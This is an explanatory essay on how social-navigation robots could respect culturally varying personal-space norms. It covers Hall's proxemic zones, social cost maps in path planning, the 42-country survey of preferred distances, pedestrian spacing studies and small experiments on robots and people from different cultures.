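# Teaching Robots Unwritten Rules of Personal Space Across Cultures

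## Personal space and how a robot chooses a path

Social navigation is robot movement among people that avoids collisions and respects people's comfort and expectations. In some of its first trials, a robot called RHINO guided museum visitors in Bonn in 1997, and another called MINERVA did so in Washington, D.C., a year later. According to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), both robots served thousands of requests while their software treated people as obstacles that do not react. That assumption works well enough for avoiding collisions, but robots that rely on it tend to get in people's way.

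*A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) sets two minimum conditions. The robot must detect people and put their safety first, and its behaviour must cause them little disturbance, discomfort or confusion. Ideally, it also shows where it is about to go and resolves conflicts in a socially acceptable way, even if its own task suffers. To meet these conditions, a designer has to know what disturbs people, which depends on spacing habits that vary from place to place and that hardly anyone has written down.

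A delivery robot is travelling along a corridor 2 m wide as a person walks towards it. The robot is half a metre wide and the person is about as broad at the shoulders, which leaves 1 m of free width. If each stays 15 cm from the wall on their own side, they pass 70 cm apart. The robot has a few seconds to choose a side, a clearance and a speed.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of hallway encounters between people and robots, reviews earlier work in which Pacchierotti and colleagues had robots begin avoiding people early and move to the culturally appropriate side. They later measured comfort at different passing distances and found that close passes invaded personal space and very wide detours looked inefficient, so a robot can leave too much room as well as too little. Choosing a side is harder than choosing a distance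 because the walker is choosing one too. If the robot misjudges the walker and both move the same way, the walker makes a surprised correction, the robot reacts to it, and the two sway back and forth in what roboticists call the reciprocal dance.

### Tacit norms, conventions and preferences

A spacing norm is a shared expectation about how close to come to other people, how to pass them or where not to walk. The walker in the corridor follows several of these norms and would notice at once if the robot broke one, but she could probably say little more than "don't get too close" if asked to state them.

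Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," such as how to ride a bicycle or swim. He argued that this is because people can describe what they attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of the other things they rely on while doing so. Someone walking past a robot attends to getting past, and relies on the robot's speed, its angle of approach and the width of the gap without picking any of them out.

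A cyclist who gets balance wrong falls over, but only other people's reactions show that someone has misjudged spacing. An older remark by the linguist Edward Sapir therefore fits spacing better. In *The Unconscious Patterning of Behavior in Society* (1927), Sapir wrote that people respond to gesture by an elaborate code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". He thought such codes could still be described. Speakers of Yana, a language of northern California, built words by rules they were not conscious of, yet an investigator could find and formulate those rules. Sapir distrusted people's own accounts of their behaviour, which can differ seriously from the forms they follow.

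A tacit norm is one that people follow and enforce but cannot fully state. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall applied this idea to the distance people keep from each other, and named the study of that distance proxemics. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior*, Hall (1963) compared spacing to tone of voice and warned that direct questions would reveal few, if any, of the variables that matter. He proposed instead that observers code each encounter on eight scales, including posture, touch, gaze, body heat and loudness of voice. His warning applies to any survey that asks people what distance they prefer.

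What people do in a corridor may reflect a personal preference, a convention or a norm. A walker has a personal preference if, for example, she wants plenty of space from anything on wheels because a trolley once hit her ankle. Her preference doesn't apply to anyone else, and the only way to learn it is from her. Keeping to the right is a passing-side convention, which is useful because others follow it too. Keeping left would work just as well, and a visitor from a place where people keep left will switch after a near miss or two without feeling wronged. Someone who stops a few inches from a stranger in an otherwise empty corridor breaks a norm, and the stranger will resent it even if it blocks nobody's way.

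Such resentment can persist even when a person understands the other culture's habits. Hall described a fellow anthropologist who had worked with the French for 12 years and knew well how they stand in conversation, but still barricaded himself behind his desk because he felt that they came too close.

In practice the categories overlap. A convention can become a norm, so that people glare at anyone who walks on the wrong side. A recording of a walker who moves right and leaves 70 cm of space looks the same whether a preference, a convention or a norm produced it, so anyone trying to learn the rule from such recordings can't tell which of the three it is.

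### Hall's four zones

Robot designers most often use the distances from Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), which divides the space around a person into four zones. Intimate distance extends to 0.46 m (18 inches), personal distance to 1.22 m (4 feet) and social distance to 3.66 m (12 feet), with public distance beyond. The boundaries fall roughly where people begin to perceive each other differently. At intimate distance, people feel each other's warmth and see each other's faces as distorted. Personal distance ends about where two people could touch fingers if both extended their arms. Impersonal business takes place at social distance, and at 12 feet an alert person has room to take evasive action.

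Each of Hall's zones has a near and a far phase. The 70 cm pass in the corridor falls in the near phase of personal distance (0.46–0.76 m), where one person can take hold of another. Hall associated that phase with spouses rather than strangers.

The figures look more exact than the evidence behind them. Hall began by talking to the linguist George Trager, who stood still while Hall changed his distance. Whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the gap. This gave eight distances, but after watching people in social situations, Hall decided that eight was too many and cut them to four. He based his descriptions of the zones on observations of and interviews with healthy, middle-class adults, mainly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many of them in business or the professions. Hall called the result "only a first approximation" and said it did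 not represent even Americans in general. He added that noise and poor light bring people closer together, and that how they feel about each other at the time is decisive.

Hall's distances are also hard to apply to a corridor, because his subjects were mostly talking, working or sitting together, whereas passing someone takes a second or two. He did describe how passengers on a crowded subway, pressed to within intimate distance of strangers, make it less intimate by keeping still, tensing the muscles that touch someone and fixing their eyes on nothing in particular. Whether 20 cm is acceptable can therefore depend on what else a person does, which a table of distances leaves out.

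Later writers also give different versions of the table. Robotics papers generally round Hall's outer boundary to 3.6 m. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 42 countries, attributes to Hall a public zone that starts at 2.1 m. A reference entry from EBSCO, a library database company, puts that boundary at 10 feet. *Personal space diagram*, a page on the popular site Interesting Thing of the Day, leaves an unexplained gap between the personal and social zones.

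| Source | Intimate | Personal | Social | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | to 0.46 m | 0.46–1.22 m | 1.22–3.66 m | from 3.66 m |
| Sorokowska and colleagues | to 0.46 m | 0.46–1.22 m | 1.22–2.10 m | from 2.10 m |
| EBSCO | to 0.46 m | 0.46–1.22 m | 1.22–3.05 m | from 3.05 m |
| Interesting Thing of the Day | 0.15–0.45 m | 0.5–1.2 m | 1.5–3.6 m | from 3.6 m |

The 2.1 m figure probably comes from the 7-foot boundary Hall drew between the near and far phases of social distance. Sorokowska and colleagues write that people minimise eye contact beyond 2.1 m, whereas Hall held that maintaining it becomes more important between 7 and 12 feet.

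The discrepancy affects how much time a robot has to react. A designer might have the robot slow down and move over once the walker crosses from public into social distance. If the robot moves at 1 m/s and the walker at 1.3 m/s, the gap closes by 2.3 m every second. Hall's boundary leaves about 1.6 seconds before they meet, and the boundary in the 42-country paper leaves about 0.9 seconds.

### Contact and non-contact cultures

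Hall wrote that a distance considered intimate in one culture might be personal or even public in another. He distinguished contact cultures, whose members stand closer and touch more, from non-contact cultures, whose members stand farther apart and touch less. The terms came from the Swiss ethologist Heini Hediger, who had sorted animal species in the same way. Sorokowska and colleagues summarize the contact group as southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, and the non-contact group as North America, northern Europe and Asia.

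The MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101* gives the standard example of an American who keeps backing away from a Middle Eastern conversation partner whose social distance is shorter. Hall interviewed people on both sides of such meetings. Arab subjects felt shut out by Americans who withdrew and spoke in voices that seemed suspiciously low. The Americans found the Arabs' gaze, touch and breath disturbing because their own culture reserved such behaviour for intimate relationships. Hall cautioned that his Arab data came from a very small part of that culture.

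Support for the split is mixed. Early studies found that Mediterranean groups prefer to stand closer than northern Europeans and North Americans, but many of those studies took place in the United States with foreign and American students. Some later work confirmed the pattern and some did not. Sorokowska and colleagues add that results for Asian societies conflict, that nobody had examined African countries before their survey, and that contact norms can vary widely between countries on the same continent.

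Hall's categories also divided people within a single country. The Americans he called non-contact were mainly of northern European origin, and he wrote that Black Americans, Spanish Americans and people from southern European cultures had very different patterns. A robot in a Chicago hospital would encounter people from all of these groups.

### How a planner finds a path

Navigation software usually has two layers. A global planner uses a map of walls and other fixed objects to plan a route through the building as a series of waypoints. A local planner steers towards the next waypoint and responds to anything that moves, so it handles the encounter in the corridor.

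A common method starts from a cost map, which divides the floor into small squares, perhaps 5 cm on a side, and gives each a number for how undesirable it would be to drive there. Squares inside a wall are off limits, squares beside a wall get a modest number, and open floor gets a number near zero. When the sensors detect the walker, the software raises the numbers around her by an amount called the social cost, which is highest close to her body and falls with distance.

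The program then searches for a route, starting from the robot's own square and spreading outwards from neighbour to neighbour. For each square, it records the lowest total penalty for getting there. It always extends the route with the lowest total so far, and when it reaches the goal it traces the route back. Because the walker keeps moving, the software repeats the search several times a second, often with a forecast of where she will be next. A local planner can set the speed by simulating a second or two of driving at various speeds and turning rates and scoring each short run against the map.

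Mavrogiannis and colleagues write the general problem as a choice of the path τ that minimises

c(τ) + λ · cˢ(τ, τ̃)

without hitting anything. Here c is the robot's own cost, such as time to the goal. The social cost cˢ depends also on τ̃, the predicted paths of the other people, and λ is a weight that sets how much their comfort counts against the robot's errand. Made-up numbers for the corridor show what the weight does:

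| Option | Own cost | Social cost | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down the middle, passing 10 cm away | 10 | 4 | **10.8** | 14 | 30 |
| Move over, passing 70 cm away | 11 | 1 | 11.2 | **12** | 16 |
| Wait in a doorway until the walker has gone by | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | **15** |

The option the robot chooses, in bold, changes from column to column, even though the walker and the corridor stay the same. With a low weight the robot passes close to her, with a medium weight it makes room, and with a high weight it gives way completely.

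Some planners treat personal space as a hard boundary instead of a penalty. In this corridor, the robot and the person can be at most 1 m apart, even when both are pressed against the walls, so a boundary at 1.22 m would leave no path and the robot would stop. A penalty lets the robot pass close to someone when the alternatives are worse. Robots can also stall because the planner overestimates the uncertainty about where people will go and finds no safe path when one exists. This is known as the freezing robot problem. One remedy is to use a planner that models people as cooperating with the robot, as they do with each other.

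Some path-planning models still use Hall's zones. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the cost around each person from four components, one per zone, each with its own radius, spread and weight. Other models replace the circular zones with egg-shaped ones, because people value the space in front of them more than the space behind or beside them.

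Researchers also use the zones to score robots afterwards. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, reports the share of time each control method spent in each zone. ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule, intruded least on intimate space but succeeded in only one run in five at a narrow turn. MPPI controllers, which sample many possible movements and favour the highest-scoring ones, spent much of their time at intimate distance in tight scenes, yet people often rated them among the best. *RESONATE* concludes that "distance preservation is not the only thing that matters to humans". A robot that always keeps its distance may still annoy people by hesitating or getting stuck.

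### Three ways to set the social cost

The search for a path is routine, but someone must first set how far the cost around a person extends, how steeply it falls with distance, how much it weighs against delay, and which side of the corridor has the lower cost.

With a fixed default, the designer chooses one setting and the robot uses it everywhere. It might keep right, leave 70 cm and slow to walking pace near people in both Lima and Osaka. This behaviour is easy to test and explain. But if the designer took the distances from Hall, the robot keeps the distances that north-eastern American professionals kept in the 1960s, wherever it is used.

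Local calibration keeps the form of the rule but adjusts its settings for a country, site, group or person. The same robot might pass on the left in one building and on the right in the next, leave more room in a care home, and keep farther from an employee who has asked for that. Someone has to measure preferences for each place or person and decide how large an area counts as local.

Learning from demonstration infers the social cost, or the behaviour itself, from recordings of people walking or of robots under human control. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the costs that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. If people regularly walk an extra metre to avoid passing between two others in conversation, the method assigns a high cost to the space between them, and the planner then searches the map as before. Another technique trains a policy, a rule that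 turns what the robot senses directly into its next movement. The policy is often a neural network and may contain no cost map to inspect. With either technique, the result depends on who was walking in the recordings and on whether people treat a robot as they treat each other.

A designer can combine these methods. A robot could keep the same minimum clearance everywhere, use a setting for each building to decide which side to pass on, and learn from recordings how people walk around a group in conversation.

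## A survey of preferred distances in 42 countries

To calibrate a robot for each country, a designer needs to know the distance people there prefer. The largest set of these figures comes from a survey that Sorokowska and colleagues ran in 2013 with 8,943 people at 53 sites. The team sought ordinary community members rather than students, and local researchers recruited them through advertisements, through personal contacts and at shopping malls. The respondents were 17 to 88 years old, with an average age of 39.

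Each respondent filled in a paper questionnaire with a drawing of two human figures, A and B, at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Respondents imagined that they were A and that B was approaching to talk, then marked where B should stop for them to stay comfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The drawing needed little translation, which made it easier to ask the same question in every country.

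### The average distance to a stranger

Sorokowska and colleagues give overall averages of 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for a close person, but these can't be averages of the answers. *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (Jarrett, 2017) describes the paper's chart of country means. The means for strangers run from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, with England near the middle at about 1 m. The smallest mean for a close person is Norway's, at about 40 cm, so the average over all countries can't be 31.9 cm.

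The same three numbers appear in the paper's regression table as intercepts. An intercept is the model's prediction for a case in which every other variable is zero. Here that would mean a country with an average temperature of 0 °C and a score of zero on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy that runs from 0 to 1. No country scores anywhere near zero. With a temperature of 10 °C and an index of 0.8, and the other variables left at zero, the model predicts

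135.1 − (0.82 × 10) − (34.1 × 0.8) ≈ 100 cm

for a stranger. A second analysis of the same data agrees. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, looked at 20 of the European countries. In ten of them the average distance to a stranger was near or above 100 cm, and for acquaintances only Hungary and Estonia averaged more than that. About 1 m is therefore a better summary of what people asked of strangers. A designer who copied the 135 cm would leave a third more room than that.

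### Neighbours at opposite ends

MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) lists the countries with the shortest and longest preferred distances from strangers. People in Argentina accepted the shortest distance, followed by those in Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria. People in Romania wanted the longest, followed by those in Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda.

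The survey's results only partly fit Hall's division into contact and non-contact cultures. Argentina and Peru preferred short distances, as his scheme predicts, but Saudi Arabia, a contact culture, was at the long end of the range. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* reports that Saudis wanted more distance from people close to them than Argentinians wanted from strangers. The United States, which Hall's scheme counts as non-contact, had the 13th shortest distance of the 42, at about 89 cm.

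The Saudi result has another possible explanation, because the drawing didn't show whether B was a man or a woman. Of the 198 Saudi respondents, 111 were women. If many of them pictured a man, the average may reflect rules about contact between the sexes more than a general liking for distance. Sorokowska and colleagues found an especially large difference between men's and women's answers in Saudi Arabia. Hall's Arab interviewees were also describing whole conversations, whereas a mark on a line records only distance.

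Geography is a poor guide to preferred distance, even among neighbouring countries. Romania and Hungary had the two longest preferred distances in the survey, while Bulgaria, Austria and Ukraine, which each border at least one of them, had some of the shortest. A robot maker that chose one setting for central and eastern Europe would apply it to countries at both ends of the ranking.

The ranking of countries also changes with the relationship. Romanians kept strangers farthest away but let people close to them come to about 50 cm, one of the shortest distances in the survey. Hungarians kept even their loved ones at least 75 cm away. Sorokowska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 between the distances for strangers and acquaintances, but only 0.38 between those for strangers and close people. In *Recommended distances for physical distancing during COVID-19 pandemics reveal cultural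 connections*, Chai, El Mossadeq and colleagues used the country figures and found correlations above 0.6 for all three pairs, so the distances may be more strongly linked between countries than between individuals. A designer has to decide which relationship a robot resembles. A delivery robot on the street is presumably a stranger, but a robot that has worked in a care home for a year may not be.

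### Temperature, gender and age

Sorokowska and colleagues then looked for variables that might explain the differences. They used a multilevel model, which accounts for the likely similarity of answers from people in the same country. It included each person's age and gender and six features of the place, among them temperature, disease burden, population growth and how strongly people favour their own group. Of those six, only temperature had a clear effect.

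| | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each °C warmer | −0.82 cm | no clear effect | +1.27 cm |
| Women compared with men | +3.67 cm | +2.65 cm | no clear effect |
| Each year of age | no clear effect | +0.08 cm | +0.08 cm |

Suppose a company moves its robots from a city with an average temperature of 5 °C to one with an average of 25 °C. The model predicts that people there will accept strangers about 16 cm closer (20 degrees × 0.82 cm per degree). The standard error is 0.33 cm per degree, so the 95% range is about 3 to 29 cm. The model also predicts that people there will keep about 25 cm more distance from those they are emotionally close to.

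The paper suggests that people in cold places may stand close to those they know well to keep warm, but the team made this guess after seeing the result. The team ran 18 tests, comparing six features of place with three distances, and about one test would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for an effect on distance from people they know well is strong even allowing for the number of tests (p < 0.001). The evidence for an effect on distance from strangers, which matters more for a robot, is weaker (p = 0.015).

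Temperature also fails to predict preferred distances in several countries at the ends of the ranking, so a designer who relied on it would get them wrong. People in Saudi Arabia and Uganda, which are warm, preferred large distances, while people in Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria, which have cold winters, preferred small ones.

Age and gender matter less. The model predicts that a 70-year-old will prefer to stand about 3 cm farther from an acquaintance than a 30-year-old will. Women preferred longer distances than men, contrary to the team's expectation and most earlier studies. The gap varied between countries and was especially large in Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Malaysia, Hong Kong, Brazil, Austria and India. A robot that made the same adjustment for women everywhere would therefore be wrong in many places, and whether it should guess people's gender at all is a separate question.

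### Differences within a country

A country's average is only useful as a robot setting if people in that country prefer similar distances. The article itself reports no variance components, which would show how much of the total variation is between countries and how much is within them. Each country's standard deviation appears only in a supplementary table.

Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj (2021), in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, report that the 614 Croatians in the survey preferred an average distance of 108.9 cm from a stranger, with a standard deviation of 28.7 cm. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of Croatians chose a distance between 80 and 138 cm. That range is almost exactly the one between the averages for Argentina and Romania, the two most extreme countries, so typical answers within Croatia varied about as much as the averages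 did across all 42 countries.

A rough estimate can extend this to the whole survey. The 42 country means cover about 60 cm. Among 42 values on a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about 4.4 standard deviations apart, which puts the standard deviation between countries at about 14 cm. If people in other countries vary as much as Croatians do, the share of the variation that lies between countries is

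14² / (14² + 28.7²) ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth. A designer who used one worldwide average would typically miss a person's preference by about 32 cm. With the right average for each country, the typical miss would still be about 29 cm.

This estimate assumes that Croatia is typical. Some of the spread must come from people marking a paper scale carelessly, which would make individuals look more different than they are. But small samples push some country averages too high or too low, which exaggerates the differences between countries. A country setting would remove most of the error only if the estimate were badly wrong.

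Hromatko and colleagues also tried to explain why Croatians prefer different distances from each other. They gave the same task to Croatians online in April and May 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Age, gender, household size, settlement size and living on an island together explained 3.2% of the variation in distance to strangers. Adding disgust, aversion to germs, perceived vulnerability to infection and anxiety about COVID-19 raised this to 15.2%, but a robot can't see these attitudes. Islanders wanted more distance from strangers than mainlanders did, but not from acquaintances or close people.

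### From a conversation to a corridor

The survey measured how close people would let someone come to talk, so its figures are as hard to apply to a corridor as Hall's. Even Argentina's average for strangers is more than the 70 cm between the robot and the walker in the 2 m corridor. A planner that treated the survey averages as minimum clearances would reject that pass in all 42 countries. In Romania or Croatia, where the average exceeds the 1 m available, it would find no way past, though hardly anyone would expect a human stranger to turn back in such a corridor.

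The figures might still be useful as relative settings. A designer could keep the 70 cm for an average country and scale it in proportion to the survey's distances, which would give about 56 cm in Argentina and 98 cm in Romania. This assumes, without evidence from the survey, that people who want more room in conversation also want proportionally more when someone passes, and that they treat a robot as they treat a person.

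Some of the samples are also weak. Romania's average, the highest of all, comes from 56 people, of whom 8 were men. The imbalance probably matters little, because women and men differed by 3.67 cm on average, so an even split would lower Romania's figure by only about 1 cm. If answers in Romania varied as much as those in Croatia, chance alone could move the average of 56 people by about 8 cm either way. A more serious problem is that the survey had 53 sites in 42 countries, so at least 31 countries had only one. Data from a single site can't separate a country's habits from those of one city, or of the people one research team happened to reach.

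Sorokowska and colleagues list other problems. Respondents marked all three distances on the same sheet, so they may have chosen each answer relative to the others. The phrase "a close relationship" may have suggested a short distance. And the survey recorded preferences, which can differ from what people do when someone is standing in front of them.

Two later studies offer indirect evidence that the stated distances are related to behaviour. Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal distancing preferences, touch behaviors to strangers, and country-level early dynamics*, compared 41 countries and found fewer early COVID-19 cases where people said they preferred more distance from strangers. Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020), in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, found a similar pattern in 40 countries. They used image software to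 measure the distances from the 2017 paper's chart.

Comparisons of distancing and infection rates across countries are unreliable because countries also differed in testing, lockdowns and when the virus arrived. Chai and colleagues compared official distancing rules with infection rates. In May 2020, countries that recommended more than 1 m had slightly lower transmission, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. By August, they had significantly higher transmission. A link between the distances people say they prefer and infections in the first weeks of a pandemic is therefore weak evidence of how close people actually stand.

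### Walking in single file

Researchers have measured walkers in different countries directly, though in a simpler situation than a corridor encounter. *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures* (Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty, 2009) compares people walking in single file around a closed loop in Germany and in Kanpur, India. In Kanpur, chairs and ropes marked out the path, which was 17.3 m long and, on the straights, 0.8 m wide, too narrow for overtaking. Groups of 15 to 34 people were told to walk without pushing or overtaking, and a camera timed each person over a 2 m stretch. People also walked the loop alone, at almost the same speed in both countries (1.27 m/s in India and 1.24 m/s in Germany).

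In company the groups differed. The researchers described each with a straight line,

h = a + b · v

where h is the distance from one person to the next, measured from body to body and so including the body itself, and v is the walking speed. The constant a is the space a person takes up at a standstill, and b is the extra space for each additional metre per second. For India, a was 0.22 m and b was 0.89 s. For Germany, a was 0.36 m and b was 1.04 s. At 0.5 m/s this gives 0.67 m between Indian walkers and 0.88 m between German ones.

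With 34 people in a 17.3 m loop, the average distance between walkers had to be about 51 cm in any country, so they could choose only how fast to walk. At that distance, the fitted lines give a speed of about 0.33 m/s for the Indian group and about 0.14 m/s, almost a stop, for the German group.

In the survey, German respondents wanted about 90 cm between themselves and a stranger, but Germans in the most crowded loop walked at little more than half that distance, measured between the centres of their bodies. The two results are compatible because the walkers had agreed to take part, were facing someone's back instead of a face, and may have known each other, since they were students and staff of one institute. The distance people say they prefer for conversation is therefore a poor guide to what they will tolerate in a queue.

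Chattaraj and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups partly to culture, but their design doesn't rule out other explanations. The Indian group was all male, while the German group was mixed. They tested only one group in one place in each country. The Indian walkers' speeds also varied more. With 15 people in the loop, they ranged from 0.63 to 1.11 m/s, compared with 0.81 to 0.96 m/s in Germany.

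A French experiment makes a simple cultural explanation harder to defend. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) reports a slope b of 0.75 s for France and recalculates the slope for neighbouring Germany as 1.01 s. The French slope differs from the German one about twice as much as the Indian slope does. The paper calls the cultural differences weak and stresses that in all three countries, speed increases linearly with the space ahead at distances below 1 m.

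For a robot that has to follow people through a crowd, that shared pattern is more useful than a table of preferred distances. The pattern is a rule with two settings, a and b, which a designer can measure at a site by filming people as they walk. The survey gives one distance per country, regardless of how fast people are moving.

### Distances during the pandemic

Preferences also change over time. Croy, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 and Social Distancing*, compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 responses in total. The first, which was separate from the 2013 survey, took place two years before the pandemic. The second was in May and June 2021, when infection rates were fairly low. Preferred distances were 54% larger in the second survey, and they had grown in every country and for every type of relationship. The increase was larger among people who considered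 themselves more vulnerable to disease.

An increase of that size would raise a country's average from 1 m to 1.54 m, which is more than Romania's average in 2013. A robot still using its country's correct 2013 setting could therefore have been further off in 2021 than a robot using almost any other country's setting would have been in 2013.

The Croatian figures show a smaller rise at the start of the pandemic. Between 2013 and spring 2020, the average preferred distance to a stranger grew by 31%, from 108.9 to 142.1 cm, while the distance to a close person grew by 10%. Answers about strangers also varied much more, with the standard deviation almost doubling to 55.7 cm. The samples aren't fully comparable, since the 2020 respondents answered online, about four in five were women and nearly half lived on islands. But the 3.67 cm difference between women and men in the model is far too small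 to account for a rise of 33 cm.

Croy and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people reported touching others more often during the pandemic than before it, even though they wanted more distance. They may have touched family more while avoiding everyone else, or they may have drawn the distance they thought they ought to want while public campaigns were telling them to keep apart. In the second case, a designer who raised a robot's clearance by 54% would have been following official advice more than people's comfort.

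It is uncertain whether the increase lasted, because the second survey ended in June 2021, during the pandemic. Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic*, tested people before the pandemic, early after the outbreak and again later. They found that after the outbreak people perceived others as farther away than they were. Someone who misjudges distance this way might mark a longer distance on paper but still be comfortable with the old distance in person. Only measurements of people's actual spacing, repeated every few years, would show whether a robot's settings needed to change.

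## Experiments with robots and people from different cultures

These surveys and walking experiments studied the distance people keep from each other. A few researchers have also tested whether people from different cultures keep different distances from robots. In the three most direct tests, people stood beside real robots, judged videos of a virtual robot, or drove a simulated one.

### Placing two small robots

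Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to position Nao robots, which are humanoid and 56 cm tall, for a conversation. Each group had six men and six women. In one task, participants imagined two Naos having a friendly chat. One robot was already in position, and they put the other where it seemed comfortable. In the other, they placed the second robot and then joined the conversation themselves. The robots' lights were on, but they didn't move or speak.

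People talking in a group usually stand facing a shared space in the middle, an arrangement researchers call an F-formation. A newcomer needs a place on the edge of that space, and the others often shift to make room. The task that included the participant in the group therefore measured the group's shape as well as distance.

| Average distance in cm (standard deviation) | Arab participants | German participants |
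|---|---|---|
| Between the robots, talking alone | 39.8 (8.3) | 42.3 (8.2) |
| Between the robots, with the participant | 60.2 (18.6) | 59.1 (17.7) |
| From the participant to the robots | 65.8 (19.7) | 85.6 (26.3) |

When participants stood equally far from both robots, the Arab groups formed a nearly equilateral triangle, with the person about 59 cm from the midpoint between the robots. The German groups formed a longer triangle, with the person about 80 cm from that midpoint.

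The result fits Hall's description of Arabs as a contact culture but not the 42-country survey, in which Saudis wanted more distance than most. This may be partly because "Arab" covers many countries, and Eresha and colleagues don't give their participants' nationalities.

The size of the difference is very uncertain. The paper reports the difference as significant at p < 0.01, but a simple comparison of the two averages, using the published standard deviations, gives a 95% range from about 0 to 40 cm. The groups also overlapped a good deal. If the distances follow bell curves, a randomly chosen German participant would stand farther from the robots than a randomly chosen Arab participant about 73% of the time.

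Both groups placed the two robots about 40 cm apart when the robots talked only to each other. Eresha and colleagues had expected the Germans to leave a wider gap, and they suggest that neither group saw the robots as members of its own culture. The robots' size could also explain the result. A Nao is about a third of the participants' height, so if people scale spacing to body height, a 20 cm difference in spacing between humans would shrink to about 6.5 cm between Naos. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

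### When the robots moved

The team then tested whether people prefer robots that keep the distance usual in their own culture. Two Naos stood 1.5 m from the participant and talked to each other in gibberish. After a while they looked at the participant, walked over, said hello and continued talking in gibberish. They stopped at 65 cm in the Arab setting and 85 cm in the German one. Twelve Arabs and 12 Germans, mostly the same people as before, experienced both settings in varying order.

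In each group, half preferred the Arab setting and half the German one. Half of the participants didn't notice that the distance changed. The gibberish unsettled several people, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. The face-detection software sometimes mistook other objects in the room for faces, so the robots looked away from the person they were talking to, which some participants found rude.

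The researchers then looked only at the 13 people who had noticed the distance and weren't distracted. Five of the six Arabs preferred the Arab setting. Four of the seven Germans preferred the German one, two preferred the Arab one and one liked neither. So nine of the 12 people with a preference chose their own culture's setting. If they had chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because the team picked out this subgroup after finding nothing in the full sample.

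Scores on a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots predicted people's choices better than culture did. Those who preferred the closer robots had scored 2.75 on average beforehand, against 3.68 for those who preferred the more distant ones. The Arab and German averages were almost the same, at 3.19 and 3.25.

### A robot approaching a group

Joosse, Poppe and colleagues (2014) surveyed 181 people online in China, the United States and Argentina for *Cultural Differences in How an Engagement-Seeking Robot Should Approach a Group of People*. Respondents watched videos of a virtual robot approaching a group and rated how appropriate the approach was. They preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate zone, as they would expect a person to do.

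Chinese respondents considered closer approaches appropriate than Americans did. The team had expected the same of Argentinians, whose culture Hall's scheme counts as contact, but their ratings were closer to the American ones. The scheme counts Asia as non-contact, so it failed for both China and Argentina. The 42-country survey, published three years later, makes the Argentinian result less surprising. Its averages for Argentina and the United States differed by only about 9 cm, which the earlier survey could easily have missed given its size.

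The Chinese result rests on only 29 people, compared with 86 Americans and 66 Argentinians. With groups of 29 and 86, chance alone can shift the difference between two average ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations either way. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies of culture and robots, also lists different average ages for the groups: 43 for the Americans, 33 for the Argentinians and 30 for the Chinese. The Chinese respondents may have accepted a closer robot partly because they were younger. Age hardly affected the distances people wanted from each other in the 42-country survey, but it may matter more with robots if younger people are more used to machines.

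A video can show how a robot moves, but no robot approaches the viewer. Respondents also judged how a robot should treat other people, which is closer to stating a norm than to reporting their own comfort. Eresha and colleagues let participants choose where to stand, so the two experiments may have measured different things.

### Drivers bring their own distances

A telepresence robot is a screen and camera on wheels that someone drives from elsewhere to attend a meeting or visit a relative. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) had 774 people in the United States and India drive one in an online simulation. The two groups kept different distances from the people they met, and the differences matched earlier research on personal space in the two countries.

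This is the largest of the three experiments, and in some ways the most surprising. Hall thought that people judge distance partly by sensations such as another person's warmth or breath. The cultural difference appeared even though drivers at a computer can't feel these sensations and nobody can bump into them. The simulation can't show how much of that difference would remain with a real robot, when the driver has to worry about hitting someone.

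A robot trained on recordings of human drivers learns their spacing too. If Americans drove the robot during training and the company then sells it in India, it will keep American distances there, although nobody chose them as a setting. Training it in India wouldn't solve the problem if the drivers were still American engineers, because the distance in the simulation varied with the driver.

Mixing drivers from several countries doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose half the drivers stop 66 cm from people and the other half stop at 86 cm, as the Arab and German participants did with the Naos. A policy that learns the average will stop at 76 cm, a distance typical of neither group. For a policy to learn each group's distance, the training data must record who was driving and who was standing in front of the robot.

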